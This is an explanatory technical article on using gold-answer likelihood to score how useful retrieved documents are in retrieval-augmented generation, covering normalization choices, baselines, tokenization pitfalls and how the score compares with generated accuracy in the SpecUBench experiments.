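# Gold-answer likelihood as a measure of document usefulness, and where it departs from generated accuracy

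## What is a useful document, and why measure usefulness by probability?

Retrieval-augmented generation (RAG) is a method of answering questions in which a language model reads documents relevant to the question before writing its answer. Huang and Huang (2024), in *The Survey of Retrieval-Augmented Text Generation in Large Language Models*, trace it to work by Lewis and colleagues in 2020. A RAG system has two main components. The *retriever* searches a collection and ranks its documents for the question. The *generator*, a language model, reads the few top-ranked documents and writes the answer.

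Anyone who builds such a system needs to know which documents help the generator. A common test uses a question with a known correct answer, the *gold answer*. The tester gives a language model a candidate document and the question, then computes the probability the model assigns to the gold answer. This probability is the *gold-answer likelihood*, and the test treats documents that produce a higher likelihood as more useful.

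Jurafsky and Martin's *Speech and Language Processing* (2026) illustrates RAG with the question of what year *The Magic Flute* premiered. The retriever returns a few passages about the opera. The system builds a prompt from these passages, an instruction to answer from them, and the question, and the generator continues the prompt with "1791". The system could ask the model without any passages, but a model's stored knowledge stops at its training date, leaves out private files, and is unreliable. Jurafsky and Martin cite work from 2024 in which models gave made-up answers to legal questions 69% to 88% of the time.

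### Relevant, answer-bearing, useful

A passage on the plot of *The Magic Flute* is relevant to the question of what year the opera premiered, but it doesn't help answer it. A passage on Mozart's death in December 1791 doesn't mention the premiere, but a program that searches for the answer text will accept it because it contains "1791". A passage that records the first performance, in Vienna on 30 September 1791, is relevant and states the answer, but it is still not useful to a generator that would have written "1791" without it.

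Relevance, presence of the answer text and usefulness are therefore different properties, and some are easier to measure than others. *Beyond Relevance* (Zhang, Tang and colleagues, 2026) dates the distinction between relevance and usefulness to a 1971 article by Cooper. Relevance still became the main target of search research, because annotators can judge it from the page. Usefulness to a person depends on what that person already knows and is trying to do, so search engines had to infer it from clicks and reading time. When passage labels are missing, the presence of the answer text can be used instead. Jurafsky and Martin describe a training method that treats highly ranked passages as good examples if they contain the answer string and as bad ones if they don't.

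When the reader is a language model, usefulness is much easier to observe. One can run the model on the question with the document and again without it, and compare the two answers. Zhang, Bi and colleagues (2026), in *LLM-Specific Utility for Retrieval-Augmented Generation*, who also built a benchmark on the idea, define the usefulness of a document *d* to a model *L* on a question *q* as

$$u(d; L, q) = Acc(L(q, d)) - Acc(L(q, \varnothing)).$$

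*L(q, d)* is the answer the model writes with the document, and *L(q, ∅)* is the answer it writes without one. *Acc* is *generated accuracy*, or how often the written answers are correct. Zhang and colleagues count an answer as correct if it contains any of the gold answers after standardizing the format. With one written answer per question, usefulness has three possible values: 1 if the document turns a wrong answer into a right one, 0 if it doesn't change whether the answer is correct, and −1 if it turns a right answer into a wrong one. A document that looks relevant but leads the model towards a wrong answer is a *distractor*.

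No document can be useful on a question that the model already answers correctly, because the second term is already 1 and the first cannot exceed 1. Without any document, Llama 3.1-8B, a small open model from Meta, correctly answered 36% of the questions in Natural Questions, a set of real Google queries, and 76% of those in the trivia collection TriviaQA. Even a perfect passage therefore has zero usefulness to this model on about three quarters of the trivia questions. Qwen3-8B, another small model, answered only 59% of the trivia questions unaided, so a passage can be useful to one of the two models and useless to the other.

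Zhang and colleagues derive three conditions for usefulness from their definition. The model must have a gap in its knowledge, the passage must be relevant, and the model must be able to use it. Human annotators check only for relevance, and on Natural Questions and the factual part of MS MARCO, a set of Bing queries, only about half of the passages they marked as evidence were useful to a given model. Prior knowledge cannot fully explain this on the Bing queries, since Llama 3.1-8B answered just 19% of them unaided and only 60% with the human-chosen passages in the prompt. Some of the remaining failures may come from strict matching of the answer text, but Zhang and colleagues also found that the model assigned a higher probability to the wording of the passages that helped, which suggests that ease of reading plays a part.

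Usefulness can also be defined as a relative change. *Is Relevance Propagated from Retriever to Generator in RAG?* (2025) divides the change in performance by the performance without documents, so the same gain counts for more when that performance is low. Unlike the plain difference, this ratio is undefined when performance without documents is zero, which under right-or-wrong marking is the case for every question the model cannot answer alone.

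### From tokens to the probability of an answer

A language model works on *tokens*, which are words or pieces of words. Given the tokens so far, it computes a probability for every possible next token. To write text, a program uses these probabilities to pick one token, appends it, and runs the model again. *Greedy decoding* picks the most probable token at every step, so the same prompt always gives the same answer. *Sampling* draws each token at random according to its probability, and stops when it draws a special token that marks the end of the text.

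A setting called temperature sharpens or flattens the distribution before the model samples a token. Temperature 1 leaves the model's probabilities unchanged, and as the temperature approaches zero, sampling becomes greedy decoding. In an example from Jurafsky and Martin, the most likely token has a probability of 0.44 at temperature 1, 0.59 at 0.5 and 0.95 at 0.1.

The probability of a whole answer *a* is the product of the probabilities of its tokens, each one conditional on the tokens before it:

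$$p(a \mid q, d) = \prod_{t} p(a_t \mid q, d, a_{<t}).$$

Another of Jurafsky and Martin's questions is who wrote *The Origin of Species*. In this example, "Charles" and "Darwin" count as one token each, and the numbers are invented.

| | No document | With a document |
|---|---|---|
| Probability of "Charles" | 0.30 | 0.60 |
| Probability of "Darwin" after "Charles" | 0.90 | 0.90 |
| Probability of the answer | 0.27 | 0.54 |
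| Log-probability of the answer | −1.31 | −0.62 |
| Perplexity | 1.92 | 1.36 |

With the document, the answer has a probability of 0.60 × 0.90 = 0.54, twice what it had before. All of the change is in the first token, because the surname is easy to predict after "Charles" even without the document. Programs usually add logarithms instead of multiplying probabilities. The natural logarithms here are −0.51 and −0.11, which sum to −0.62. *Perplexity* is the exponential of the average negative log-probability per token. The average here is 0.31, so the perplexity is 1.36. A lower perplexity means that the model found the text more predictable. The 0.54 is the probability that the model's answer begins with "Charles Darwin". The probability that it also stops there is 0.54 times the probability of the end token.

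The program can compute this probability without having the model generate text. It appends the gold answer to the question and document, runs the model once over the whole string, and reads off the probability of each answer token. In this procedure, called *teacher forcing*, the model always receives the true earlier tokens, even if it would have chosen different ones. For example, even if the model would have begun its own answer with "Alfred", for Alfred Russel Wallace, the calculation still uses the probability of "Darwin" after "Charles". *Learning New Facts with QLoRA* (2026) uses this procedure and averages the log-probability over only the answer tokens.

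The same paper also scores a wrong answer of the same type and subtracts that score from the gold answer's. Such a difference is called a *margin*. From here on, the word refers to its most demanding form, the gold answer's score minus that of the highest-scoring wrong answer.

The *scorer* is the model that supplies the probabilities. It may be the generator or another model, often a smaller one that takes less compute to run. Where no gold answer exists, a model can write a substitute, called a *pseudo-answer*.

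### Why researchers use the probability

The first reason to measure usefulness by likelihood is that computing it requires questions with answers, but nobody has to mark which passages are good. Human marking is slow and incomplete. Zhang and colleagues inspected passages that had helped a model but that no annotator had marked, and found that most were useful for answering the question. Annotators may never have seen them.

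The likelihood is also graded, where correctness is all or nothing. Consider the question of when the composer of *The Magic Flute* died. A passage that names Mozart as the composer supplies half of what is needed. If the model still gets the year wrong, a check of the written answer gives the passage no credit at all, while the probability of "1791" may have gone up. Dai, Xu and colleagues (2025), in *SePer*, make this case for questions that take several steps, where all-or-nothing scoring cannot show which retrieved piece did the work. They define the utility of retrieved information as the change in the model's probability of the correct answer *a\**:

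$$U(M, d) = P_M(a^* \mid d) - P_M(a^*).$$

Under this definition, as under the definition by accuracy, a document cannot help when the model already knows the answer, because a probability of 1 cannot rise. Dai and colleagues conclude that the document's utility is then exactly zero, but this also assumes that the document doesn't lower the probability, which a distractor may well do. Zhang and colleagues found that accuracy fell slightly on some questions that models could answer unaided, even when humans had chosen the passages.

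Likelihood is also faster to compute. Generating an answer takes a step of computation for each new token, whereas teacher forcing scores a fixed answer in a single forward pass (one run of the model over the text). *Training language models on first-person reactions can instil the beliefs behind them* (2026) uses likelihood outside retrieval, to find which of six fixed replies a model favours without generating any text. *alkhder at ImageEval 2026 Shared Tasks* (2026), on detecting false statements about images, reports that reading the probabilities of "true" and "false" was faster than generating and interpreting text, and that the time saved made it possible to use a larger model. The probabilities also distinguished weak preferences from strong ones, which a generated "true" does not.

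The forward pass saves even more compute when the alternative is to sample many answers and count the correct ones. If the true rate is 0.54, each sample is still only right or wrong, so it takes about 100 samples to bring the standard error down to five percentage points. The forward pass gives 0.54 directly, though it must be repeated for every candidate document and requires access to the model's token probabilities. Because this signal takes so little compute, it can also train a retriever, as *REPLUG* (Shi, Min and colleagues, 2023) proposed.

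### When the probability equals the accuracy

In one case the likelihood is exactly the quantity that it stands in for. Let the scorer and the generator be the same model with the same prompt. Let the generator sample at temperature 1, let only one wording count as correct, and let the answer come first, with no text before it. The expected accuracy is then a sum over every answer *y* that the model could write, in which each answer contributes its probability if it is correct and nothing otherwise:

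$$E[Acc] = \sum_{y} p(y \mid q, d)\,\mathbf{1}\{y = a^*\} = p(a^* \mid q, d).$$

Only the gold answer contributes to the sum. *Reinforcing General Reasoning without Verifiers* (Zhou, Liu and colleagues, 2025) gives this derivation in a setting without retrieval, where it replaces the marking of sampled answers with the probability of the reference answer. In the Darwin example, if the model always stops after the surname, we would expect about 540 correct answers in a thousand samples with the document and 270 without. Usefulness is then 0.54 − 0.27 = 0.27, whether defined by accuracy or by probability. This equality holds for the probability itself, but not for its logarithm or for an average over tokens.

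Most systems fail at least one of the conditions. Zhang and colleagues, for instance, ran all their models at temperature 0, which means greedy decoding, so each answer is either right or wrong. Suppose the wrong answer "Alfred" has a probability of 0.35 with or without the document, and the document raises the likelihood of the gold answer by 0.27, enough to overtake "Alfred". The model then moves from a wrong answer to the right one, and the document's usefulness is 1 although the likelihood rose by only 0.27.

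The condition that an answer has only one accepted wording fails about as often. A marker who accepts "Charles Darwin" will usually accept "Darwin", and Zhou and colleagues give the example of 8/5 and 1.6. The probability of a correct answer is split among the accepted wordings, so the likelihood of any one wording is at most the accuracy under sampling. *Checking the Checkers* (2026), a review of how researchers mark model answers during training, lists the failure to credit correct paraphrases as a remaining weakness of rewards that use the probability of a reference answer.

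Many models also write out their reasoning before they answer. The expected accuracy is then the probability of the gold answer after the reasoning, averaged over all the reasoning the model might produce. A single pass that places the gold answer straight after the question instead computes the probability of giving that answer immediately. Even a stock opening such as "The answer is" causes a mismatch, because the gold answer then appears later than the position where it was scored.

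## How is the probability of the gold answer turned into a document score?

A document's score is based on the probability the model assigns to the gold answer given the question and the document. Computing this probability requires an exact prompt and a rule for where the answer begins and ends. The score may also correct for the answer's length, or for the probability the model assigns to the answer without the document. Only some of these choices can change how documents rank for a given question.

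### Where the answer begins and ends

Biderman, Schoelkopf and colleagues (2024) describe in *Lessons from the Trenches on Reproducible Evaluation of Language Models* how their widely used evaluation software carries out teacher forcing. The program leaves the last answer token out of the model's input, because nothing after it needs predicting, and uses the model's last *m* predictions for an answer of *m* tokens. From the same run, it can also check whether greedy decoding would have produced the gold answer, by testing whether every gold token is the most probable one at its position.

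The wording of the prompt affects all of these numbers. *OLMES* (Gu, Tafjord and colleagues, 2024), a proposed standard for evaluating language models, puts "Question:" before each question and "Answer:" after it, and includes five worked examples at the start of the prompt. Biderman and colleagues measured how much such choices matter on ARC Challenge, a set of multiple-choice school science questions. Mistral-7B, a small open model, scored 50% when the program compared the probabilities of the full answer texts, and 72% when the prompt listed the options and the program compared the probabilities of their letters. With the same change, the score of Falcon-7B, a model of the same size, fell from 40% to 26%.

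A space at the end of the prompt can change the probability of the gold answer. Most tokenizers, the programs that split text into tokens, store a word together with the space before it, so "Charles" with a leading space and "Charles" without one are different tokens. If the prompt ends with "Answer:", the gold answer begins with the token that includes the space. Putting a space after the colon means the answer begins with the other token, which rarely appears in that position during training. *Mind the Gap* (2025), a study of multiple-choice questions, found both conventions in published work and inconsistencies within a single evaluation framework. *From Language Models over Tokens to Language Models over Characters* (2024) gives the example of a prompt containing the start of a proverb, "In the kingdom of the blind, the". Adding a space to the end makes the model's continuation depart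 from the proverb. According to *Are you going to finish that?* (2026), the same kind of mismatch is common in languages that don't reliably put spaces between words.

Chat models are trained on text with special tokens that mark whose turn it is. *Inside-Out* (2025), a study of facts that models encode but don't output, therefore includes these tokens when it scores an answer. Its scoring program builds the full sequence that would exist if the model had generated the answer, rather than simply appending the answer to the question.

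The calculation also needs a rule for where the answer ends. *Leading Whitespaces of Language Models' Subword Vocabulary Pose a Confound* (2024) points out that the probability of "mat" also covers "matron" unless the calculation includes the boundary after the word. Similarly, the probability of "Darwin" may include some of the probability of "Darwinism". Multiplying by the probability of the end token removes this excess, but it also excludes correct sentences that begin with "Darwin". A mistake at either end of the answer affects every document's score, though not necessarily by the same factor, so it can change how the documents rank.

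### Probability, logarithm or per-token average

The simplest score is the raw probability. Zhang and colleagues include this method in their benchmark, with a pseudo-answer in place of the gold answer. But a raw probability is a product with one factor per token, so it tends to be lower for longer answers. The usual correction is to take the geometric mean of the token probabilities. For an answer of *n* tokens,

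$$P_{norm}(a \mid q, d) = \left(\prod_{t=1}^{n} p(a_t \mid q, d, a_{<t})\right)^{1/n} = \exp\left(\frac{1}{n}\sum_{t=1}^{n} \log p(a_t \mid q, d, a_{<t})\right).$$

This *per-token average* is 1 divided by the perplexity. For "Charles Darwin", whose two tokens had a joint probability of 0.54, it is the square root of 0.54, or 0.73. *Aligning Dense Retrievers with LLM Utility via Distillation* (Sandhu, Mu and colleagues, 2026) uses it to measure a document's usefulness.

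For one question with one gold answer, the correction does not change the ranking of documents. The answer has the same *n* tokens whichever document the model reads, and taking the *n*th root of every score preserves their order. Taking logarithms or subtracting the same baseline from every score also preserves it. The table below extends the Darwin example to three invented documents. The probability without a document was 0.27.

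| | Document 1 | Document 2 | Document 3 |
|---|---|---|---|
| Probability of the answer | 0.54 | 0.36 | 0.18 |
| Log-probability | −0.62 | −1.02 | −1.71 |
| Per-token average | 0.73 | 0.60 | 0.42 |
| Probability minus baseline | 0.27 | 0.09 | −0.09 |
| Log-probability minus baseline | 0.69 | 0.29 | −0.41 |

The documents rank in the same order in every row. The same situation arises in WinoGrande, a test where the program scores one fixed continuation after two different prompts. Gu and colleagues concluded that the choice of normalization doesn't matter there and used none.

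Averaging per token does change how far apart the scores are. Suppose a four-token answer has a probability of 0.2401 with one document and 0.0016 with another. The raw probabilities differ by a factor of 150, but the per-token averages are 0.7 and 0.2, which differ by a factor of 3.5. This matters if a later step converts the scores into weights, as some retriever training does, because dividing log-probabilities by *n* has the same effect as raising the softmax temperature.

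Length normalization can also change a ranking when the program compares different answers, as in the test from *Learning New Facts with QLoRA* that compares the gold answer with wrong ones. Normalization offsets the advantage of short answers but may favor long ones instead, because the later tokens of a name or word are often easy to predict from the first. *Disaggregation Reveals Hidden Training Dynamics* (2025) found this in a grammar test where a model had to choose between a two-token singular verb and a one-token plural verb. After the early stages of training, the two-token verb always had the higher per-token average, so dividing by the number of tokens had overcorrected for length.

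No single normalization works best for every set of answers. Gu and colleagues compared four options on 15 models: leaving the answer's log-probability unchanged, dividing it by the number of tokens, dividing it by the number of characters, and subtracting the answer's log-probability after a bare "Answer:" with no question. Dividing by characters gave the best accuracy for all 15 models on HellaSwag, which tests choosing the most likely continuation of a text. Subtracting gave the best accuracy for all 15 on OpenBookQA, a set of science questions. They explain that some answers use unusual phrases, such as "Whirlpool bath" rather than "Bathtub", which have a low probability after any question.

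*Smoothing*, another correction, can reorder documents even for a single answer. *InfoGain-RAG* (2025), which trains a model to rerank retrieved documents, replaces each token's probability with an average over neighbouring tokens before multiplying. For example, the tokens of a two-token answer might have probabilities of 0.9 and 0.1 with document A, and 0.4 and 0.4 with document B. Without smoothing, the products are 0.09 for A and 0.16 for B, so B ranks higher. If the averaging window covers both tokens, smoothing changes A's probabilities to 0.5 and 0.5 and leaves B's unchanged. The products are then 0.25 for A and 0.16 for B, so A ranks higher.

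To give the first tokens more weight, *InfoGain-RAG* also raises each smoothed probability to a power. The published powers are 0.48 for the first three tokens and 0.40 for the rest, so the difference in weight is small. Because both powers are below 1, they also inflate the scores. A one-token answer with a probability of 0.25 scores about 0.51, so the score can no longer be read as how often the model would write the answer.

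### Subtracting the score without the document

A high gold-answer likelihood may mean only that the model knew the answer already. Subtracting the likelihood without the document removes this part. The difference of probabilities is the definition of utility that Dai and colleagues use, and *InfoGain-RAG* applies the same subtraction to its smoothed scores. The difference of logarithms is

$$\log p(a \mid q, d) - \log p(a \mid q) = \log \frac{p(a \mid q, d)}{p(a \mid q)},$$

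which is the *pointwise mutual information* (PMI) between the answer and the document, given the question. It is zero if the document leaves the probability unchanged, and 0.69 if the document doubles it.

The literature uses the same name for two other quantities. One is the fourth normalization in Gu and colleagues' comparison, which leaves out the question. The other, from *Pointwise Mutual Information as a Performance Gauge for Retrieval-Augmented Generation* (Liu, Qi and colleagues, 2024), compares the probability of the *question* with and without the documents, so it needs no gold answer.

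For a given question, the baseline is the same for every document, so it doesn't affect their order. Sandhu and colleagues describe their signal as a reduction in perplexity, but their formula has no baseline. Leaving it out doesn't affect training, because they train their scoring model only on which of two documents is better for a given question.

The baseline does matter for deciding whether to use a document at all. In the table above, document 3's probability of 0.18 looks reasonable by itself, and only subtracting the baseline shows that the gold answer was more probable without the document. The sign of the difference is reliable only if the two prompts are identical except for the document. If only the prompt with the document includes an instruction to answer briefly from the passage, part of the difference comes from the instruction.

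Subtracting probabilities and subtracting their logarithms can rank documents differently across questions. Suppose one document raises the gold probability from 0.01 to 0.05 on one question, and another raises it from 0.50 to 0.90 on a second question. The second document helped more if we subtract probabilities (0.40 against 0.04), but the first helped more if we subtract logarithms (1.61 against 0.59). The difference of probabilities is the better guide to accuracy, because it is the expected change in the share of correct answers when answers are sampled.

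A fixed cut-off on the difference, however, draws helpful examples from questions that the model finds hard and harmful ones mostly from questions it finds easy, as *InfoGain-RAG* notes. The paper used Qwen2.5-7B, a small open model, to score documents for 110,000 trivia questions, and treated a gain above 0.5 as helpful and a loss of more than 0.2 as harmful. About 70,000 combinations of question, answer and document counted as helpful and 150,000 as harmful, while 1.2 million had differences between −0.05 and 0.05. A question that scores 0.6 without a document cannot supply a helpful example, because its score can rise by at most 0.4. A question that scores 0.1 cannot supply a harmful one, because its score can fall by at most 0.1.

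*Leave-one-out* scoring uses the other retrieved documents as the baseline instead of an empty prompt. It compares the gold answer's probability with and without one document in the retrieved set, and so measures what that document adds to the others.

### Several accepted wordings

When a question has several accepted wordings, the program has to combine their probabilities into one score. Length normalization can reverse a ranking at this step. In the following example, one accepted wording has one token and the other has four.

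| | Document A | Document B |
|---|---|---|
| Probability of the one-token wording | 0.50 | 0.20 |
| Probability of the four-token wording | 0.0001 | 0.2401 |
| **Sum of probabilities** | **0.5001** | **0.4401** |
| Per-token average, one-token wording | 0.50 | 0.20 |
| Per-token average, four-token wording | 0.10 | 0.70 |
| **Mean of per-token averages** | **0.30** | **0.45** |

Document A scores higher by the sum, but document B scores higher by the mean of per-token averages, the formula Sandhu and colleagues use. The ranking reverses because of the four-token wording. Given document B, the model would write that wording about 24% of the time, but the mean uses its per-token average of 0.70.

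Only the sum corresponds to accuracy. If a marker accepts exactly these two wordings, a model sampling at temperature 1 will be right 50.01% of the time with document A and 44.01% with document B. This assumes that the two wordings are separate outcomes. If one is the beginning of the other, as "Charles" is of "Charles Darwin", each probability has to include the end token, or the sum will count some answers twice.

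Averaging the raw probabilities instead of adding them doesn't change the ranking within a question, since it divides every score by the same number, but it lowers the scores of questions with many accepted wordings relative to other questions. If a model divides a total probability of 0.9 equally among three wordings, the average is only 0.3. Dai and colleagues also average over gold answers, but they first group sampled answers by meaning, so each synonymous wording gets the whole group's probability and averaging over them doesn't lower the score.

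### Averaging over questions

To compare two retrievers, a researcher averages each one's scores over a set of questions. Averaging probabilities can rank the retrievers differently from averaging log-probabilities. Suppose there are two questions, and each retriever supplies one document per question.

| | Retriever X | Retriever Y |
|---|---|---|
| Gold probability, question 1 | 0.9 | 0.3 |
| Gold probability, question 2 | 0.01 | 0.3 |
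| **Mean probability** | **0.455** | **0.30** |
| **Mean log-probability** | **−2.36** | **−1.20** |

X has the higher mean probability, but Y has the higher mean log-probability. Of the two measures, mean probability corresponds to accuracy, again for sampled answers with one accepted wording. The expected number of correct answers is the sum of the probabilities of answering each question correctly, which is 0.91 for X and 0.60 for Y. Dividing by the number of questions, two, gives the mean probabilities in the table.

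Mean log-probability instead ranks the retrievers by the chance of getting *every* question right, because adding logarithms amounts to multiplying probabilities. That chance is 0.9 × 0.01 = 0.009 for X and 0.3 × 0.3 = 0.09 for Y. A single very low probability can therefore dominate the result, even though a probability of 0.01 is barely worse for accuracy than one of 0.05.

With greedy decoding, accuracy no longer corresponds to either average. X would get question 1 right, since an answer with a probability above one half must have the most probable token at every step, but would almost certainly get question 2 wrong. Y could get neither, one or both right, depending on the strongest wrong answers, as in the "Alfred" example. Liu and colleagues call the gold-answer likelihood the "expected answer accuracy" even though their models generate greedily. They justify this with evidence that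 models' probabilities tend to track their accuracy, an empirical claim that doesn't follow from the definitions.

A third option is the mean of per-token averages. *LUMOS* (2026), which traces what models know back to their training data, reports this figure for whole datasets. It equals the mean probability of the full answers only if every answer has one token. It is higher for longer answers, and the gap tends to grow with length, so a value of 0.7 doesn't mean that the model would answer 70% of the questions correctly.

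Subtracting a baseline doesn't affect a comparison between two retrievers if both are tested on the same questions with the same scorer, because the average baseline is the same for both and cancels out.

### Noise, long answers and missing probabilities

Sandhu and colleagues say these scores are unstable in practice because a correct answer can be worded in many ways, the computation introduces rounding errors, and the scores are sensitive to the answer's length. They also found that the raw scores were heavy-tailed, with a few extreme values, so they trained on the ranking of documents rather than on the scores.

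Rounding errors arise because a graphics processor may add the same numbers in a different order when the batch size (the number of prompts it handles at once) changes. *Beyond Reproducibility* (2026) notes that token probabilities can shift between repeated runs even when the generated text stays the same. *Understanding and Mitigating Numerical Sources of Nondeterminism in LLM Inference* (2025) measured these shifts on mathematics and programming problems. Across batch sizes, the probability of the top token had a standard deviation of roughly 0.002 to 0.005 in BF16, a common 16-bit number format, and below 0.001 in FP16, which stores more digits. Shifts this small don't matter for a document that raises the gold probability by 0.27, but two documents that differ by 0.003 are in effect tied. *InfoGain-RAG* treats scores between −0.05 and 0.05 as negligible, and that limit of 0.05 is about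 ten times the largest of these deviations.

Long answers are a more serious problem for raw probabilities. If each token has a probability of 0.7, a four-token answer has a probability of 0.24 and a 20-token answer has a probability of 0.0008. A difference of probabilities is then close to zero for every document, so no fixed cut-off can separate helpful documents from unhelpful ones. Logarithms and per-token averages keep the differences visible, so they suit answers of a sentence or more. The resulting score no longer estimates accuracy, but the raw probability of one exact 20-token sentence is also a poor estimate, since a marker would accept many other sentences.

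The last obstacle is that most commercial services return few or no token probabilities, although anyone who runs an open model can read all of them. *Log Probability Tracking of LLM APIs* (2025) tested 710 working model endpoints on OpenRouter, a marketplace for language models, and found that 164 (23%) returned log-probabilities, usually for no more than the 5 to 20 most probable tokens. Access is also shrinking. *Rethinking Verbalized Confidence for LLM-as-a-Judge* (2026) reports that Google offered log-probabilities with Gemini 2.5 Pro but withdrew them from Gemini 3.0 Pro onwards, and that Anthropic has never offered them for Claude. In the OpenAI forum thread *GPT 5.2 LogProbs support removed?*, a developer quotes an error message stating that log-probabilities are not available for reasoning models.

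A service that returns log-probabilities may still not return the gold answer's. Teacher forcing needs the probability of a text that the user supplies, but services report probabilities along the text that the model wrote, as *Certain but not Probable?* (2025) explains. If the gold answer is a single token, it may appear among the top 20 tokens listed for the first position. If it doesn't, the user learns only that its probability is no higher than the lowest one on the list. *Auditing Provenance Sensitivity in LLM Agent Action Selection* (2026) ran into this limit with two OpenAI models. It instead used yes-or-no questions and compared the probabilities of "yes" and "no" as the first token. Under one version of the prompt, even "yes" or "no" was sometimes missing from the list.

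Repeated sampling works with any service, but *Extending Minimal Pairs with Ordinal Surprisal Curves and Entropy Across Applied Domains* (2026) points out that it is less efficient than a single pass. It also works poorly for improbable answers. If the gold answer has a probability of 0.01, there is a 37% chance that it won't appear in 100 samples, so a document that doubles this probability would usually go unnoticed. Researchers therefore tend to score documents with an open model even when a closed model will write the answers. *InfoGain-RAG* took its scores from Qwen2.5-7B and used the resulting reranker to choose documents for GPT-4o and Claude 3.5 Sonnet.

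## How closely does the score match the accuracy of generated answers?

Gold-answer likelihood equals generated accuracy only under conditions that most systems don't meet, so only experiments can show how well the two agree in practice. The most direct test is SpecUBench, the benchmark that Zhang and colleagues built on their definition of usefulness. In their results for Qwen3-8B, ranking passages by likelihood moved useful passages much higher than the retriever had placed them, but accuracy with the top five passages rose by only about half a percentage point. The study's major limit is that it scores a pseudo-answer written by the model, not the gold answer.

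### How SpecUBench works

Zhang and colleagues tested four open models, Llama 3.1-8B and the 8B, 14B and 32B versions of Qwen3, on about 39,800 questions from six datasets. Most questions in Natural Questions, TriviaQA and MS MARCO need a single fact. Questions in HotpotQA and 2WikiQA require combining facts from several documents, and the task in FEVER is to judge whether a claim is true. The BGE-M3 retriever supplied the top 20 passages for each question.

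The researchers tested each passage by itself and labelled it useful to a model if the model answered wrongly without it and correctly with it. Each model therefore had to generate up to 21 answers per question, including one without any passage. The Qwen3 models ran with their reasoning mode off.

Some questions have no useful passage under this rule, either because the model answers correctly unaided or because none of the 20 passages leads it to the right answer. The ranking test leaves these questions out, so it doesn't measure how often distractors spoil a correct answer, which can only happen on questions the model would otherwise get right.

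The study compares the retriever's order with three other rankings, all of which use the model itself:

- *Likelihood ranking* scores each passage separately, by the probability of the pseudo-answer given the question and that passage.
- *Verbal ranking* shows the model all the passages together with the pseudo-answer and asks it to list them by usefulness.
- *Attention ranking* uses the model's attention weights, which control how strongly each passage's tokens influence the answer as the model writes it.

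The model writes the pseudo-answer from all 20 passages. *Distilling a Small Utility-Based Passage Selector to Enhance Retrieval-Augmented Generation* (2025), from the same research group, points out that without a pseudo-answer, likelihood scoring depends heavily on gold answers.

Zhang and colleagues measure the quality of a ranking by *NDCG@5* (normalized discounted cumulative gain over the first five places). Let *r<sub>i</sub>* be 1 if the passage in place *i* is useful and 0 if it isn't. Then

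$$DCG@5 = \sum_{i=1}^{5} \frac{r_i}{\log_2(i+1)}, \qquad NDCG@5 = \frac{DCG@5}{\text{highest possible } DCG@5}.$$

A useful passage earns 1 point in first place, 0.63 in second, 0.50 in third, 0.43 in fourth and 0.39 in fifth. Dividing the total points by the best possible total gives a perfect ranking a score of 1, which the study reports as 100.

### A large gain in ranking, a small gain in accuracy

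The table shows the overall results for Qwen3-8B. Accuracy covers all the questions, including those left out of the ranking test.

| Passages given to Qwen3-8B | NDCG@5 | Accuracy (%) |
|---|---|---|
| Top five by retriever | 52.11 | 58.05 |
| Top five by likelihood | 63.80 | 58.63 |
| Top five by verbal ranking | 64.57 | 60.81 |
| All 20 passages | – | 59.88 |

Likelihood ranking improved NDCG@5 by 11.7 points and accuracy by 0.58 points. The accuracy gain is statistically significant but amounts to only about 230 more correct answers in 39,800. For Llama 3.1-8B, accuracy rose from 57.53% to 58.40%. Attention ranking did worse than the retriever for both models, at 55.75% for Qwen3-8B and 50.19% for Llama.

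Both models were also slightly more accurate with all 20 passages than with the five that likelihood ranking chose. Likelihood ranking was better than the retriever at choosing five passages, but its practical benefit here over using all 20 was a shorter prompt.

The two measures differ partly because NDCG depends on the order of the passages, while the generator reads all five. Suppose a question has two useful passages, which the retriever puts in fourth and fifth place. Its NDCG@5 is (0.43 + 0.39) / (1 + 0.63), or 0.50. Moving them to first and second place doubles the score to 1. The generator still gets the same information, although the new order may affect how well it reads the passages.

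NDCG also gives credit for every useful passage, even when the first is enough to produce a correct answer. In that case, adding another raises NDCG but doesn't change accuracy.

The two measures also cover different questions. On Natural Questions, Qwen3-8B was right 24.7% of the time without passages and 74.6% of the time when the prompt contained only the retrieved passages that were useful to it. The difference suggests that about half of the questions had a useful passage among the 20. On TriviaQA, the same calculation gives about 36%. The remaining questions still count towards accuracy, although a better ranking of useful passages can't improve their answers.

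Finally, each label is based on a passage's effect on its own, but the generator reads the passage alongside four others that may repeat, complete or contradict it. This probably explains part of the difference between likelihood and verbal ranking. Their NDCG@5 differs by less than one point, but accuracy is 2.2 points higher with verbal ranking. On the 2WikiQA questions that Qwen3-8B could not answer unaided, accuracy was 27.4% with verbal ranking and 22.0% with likelihood. These questions need facts from more than one document, and only verbal ranking shows the model the passages together.

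Splitting the questions by whether Qwen3-8B could answer them on its own shows where likelihood ranking helped. The figures are percentage accuracies with the top five passages.

| Question set | Wrong unaided: retriever | Wrong unaided: likelihood | Right unaided: retriever | Right unaided: likelihood |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Natural Questions | 46.86 | 46.63 | 83.45 | 83.88 |
| HotpotQA | 24.97 | 27.10 | 82.59 | 84.08 |
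| TriviaQA | 72.52 | 75.67 | 92.88 | 93.53 |
| MS MARCO | 32.88 | 32.35 | 73.35 | 75.67 |
| FEVER | 76.95 | 76.28 | 95.45 | 96.10 |
| 2WikiQA | 22.70 | 22.01 | 68.67 | 70.63 |

Among questions that the model got wrong unaided, likelihood ranking gave slightly lower accuracy than the retriever on four of the six sets. Among questions that the model got right unaided, it gave higher accuracy on all six. Passages can also turn right answers wrong. With the retriever's top five, Qwen3-8B lost more than a quarter of the MS MARCO answers that it had right. Likelihood ranking probably reduces this loss because the pseudo-answer is usually correct on such questions, so a passage that contradicts it gets a low score. The NDCG figures don't measure this benefit because they cover only questions that the model got wrong unaided, which are the only ones that can have a useful passage.

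The pattern is weaker for Llama 3.1-8B. Among the questions it got wrong unaided, likelihood ranking beat the retriever on four of the six sets, most clearly on TriviaQA, where accuracy rose from 65.9% to 70.6%.

### The effect of scoring a pseudo-answer

Likelihood ranking did best on TriviaQA, where it had the highest NDCG@5 of any method for all four models. On MS MARCO, it scored below the retriever's original order for the Qwen models. Zhang and colleagues attribute the TriviaQA result to the pseudo-answers, because models answer TriviaQA questions well and likelihood ranking needs a good answer to score.

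The accuracy of answers written from all 20 passages roughly indicates how good the pseudo-answers were, since the model wrote them from the same passages. For Qwen3-8B, this accuracy was 88% on TriviaQA, 58% on Natural Questions and 43% on MS MARCO. If the pseudo-answers were about as accurate, more than half of those on MS MARCO were wrong.

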